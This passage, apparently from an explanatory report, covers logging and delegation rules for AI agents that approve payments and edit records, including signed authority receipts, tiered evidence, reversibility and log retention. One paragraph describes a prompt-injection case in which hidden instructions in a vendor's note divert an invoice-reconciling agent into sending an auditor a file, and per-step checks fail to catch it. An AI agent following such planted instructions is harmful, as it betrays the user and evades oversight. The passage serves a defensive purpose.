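| Role and limit | The director's authority to delegate a whole class of payments |
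| Options offered | A lower limit, a one-month trial, or keeping individual approvals |
| Deadline and default | An expiry date, after which the agent has to ask again |
| Escalation contact | Whoever can suspend the rule when a clerk reports a problem |
| Decision and reason | The director's signature and the reason for adopting the rule |
| Version of the gate | The software that applies the rule, with a test that withdrawing the rule stops the next payment |
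| Outcome | A list of every payment made under the rule |

Each payment then gets a short entry with the rule's version, the result of each check, and "none" in the approver field. The $48,000 payment would fall outside this rule because the account is new, so the agent would still have to ask for approval.

Bindschaedler and colleagues require anyone who writes such a rule to declare which cases it covers, what its checks test, which failures they miss and how to reverse the rule. The missed failures are easy to leave out, and one of their experiments shows why that matters. They replayed 236,532 records of machine translations that people had checked before publication, and applied a rule that let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed tests of terminology and structure. The rule spared reviewers another 8.2 per cent of the passages, but the original reviewers had changed the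 text in about 63 per cent of those.

Some of the changes smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, and the rule's tests could not detect such problems. Translators also edit for taste, so a change does not prove there was an error, and the researchers could not classify most of the edits. But every skipped review had an entry naming the rule, so they could trace the extra disagreements to it. If the log had recorded only "approved", they could not have separated mistakes in the rule's approvals from mistakes in other approvals.

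The director can sign the rule in advance. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a user signing the scope and period of an agent's authority, a hash of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the AI model. Before the agent starts work, the software publishes this receipt to a log that only accepts additions. Including the model helps when an AI system judges whether an invoice "matches", because a new model may judge differently from the one the director tested.

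Payments that each satisfy the rule can still add up to something the director never meant to allow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note divert the agent, which later asks to send the auditor a file. Whether this breaks the user's instruction depends on what earlier steps put in the file, so checking only the last step cannot catch a violation. The paper proposes keeping a trusted record, independent of the agent's own account, of the agent's steps and where each file's contents came from. For the payment rule, a running total for each supplier would expose a thief who splits $480,000 into ten invoices of $48,000.

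Sampling 59 payments made under the rule would test whether the software applied it correctly. To judge whether adopting the rule was sensible, the auditor has to examine the record of that single decision by itself.

### What a small action can leave out

Suppose the agent moves a $60 expense from "travel" to "training", and anyone in accounts can move it back. A full record would take more attention than a mistake would, so the company can drop the stored screen, the list of options, the deadline, the escalation contact, the written reason and the rehearsal. It should keep the exact change, the time, the outcome, the person or rule that allowed it, and the previous value, which is needed to reverse the change.

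*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* scales evidence in the same way. Ordinary traces and results may be enough for low-risk operations, while high-risk ones may need hashes of complete inputs and outputs, policy versions, delegation records and tamper-evident storage. The shorter record leaves the company unable to prove later that someone considered the change, which is a reasonable trade-off for a $60 expense.

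"Reversible" needs a stricter test than whether the software has an undo button. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring a saved copy can bring back a file but cannot recall a message already sent. Of the 63 public documents they examined, only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an agent's action. If a supplier's bank details are changed wrongly and the agent pays an invoice before anyone notices, retyping the old number does not bring back the money. The edit therefore needs a full record, even though it moves no money itself. The company should also consider the combined effect of small changes, because ten thousand wrong expense categories can distort a budget.

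### Retention and access

Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Records of a supplier payment may need to be kept longer, because many countries allow claims over a payment for several years. Storage is a weak reason to delete logs sooner, since Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 entries a day produces 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression, although archived screens would add to that.

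The law may require the company to erase personal data before then. Sharif's format replaces the erased entry with a *tombstone*, which keeps the entry's number, time and original hash, and gives the reason for the deletion. A reader can still check the rest of the chain and see that an entry was erased. The entry's content is gone, but less is lost if personal details are stored separately. An employer could then erase an applicant's CV and keep the evidence of when the recruiter decided and with what authority.

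Sharif also recommends identifying human operators by a role or pseudonym. A role alone is not enough, because someone else may be the "treasury manager" by the time of the audit. A pseudonym works if the company keeps a list matching pseudonyms to real names in a separate, restricted place for as long as it keeps the records.

For the $48,000 payment, the auditor needs the archived screen, but most accounts staff need only the outcome and the approval's reference number. The supplier may need to know when the payment left, where it went and whom to contact. The treasury manager should be able to read the whole record of her own decision, since she may have to defend it. Her line manager doesn't need her minute-by-minute review times, and the company should log every request to see them.
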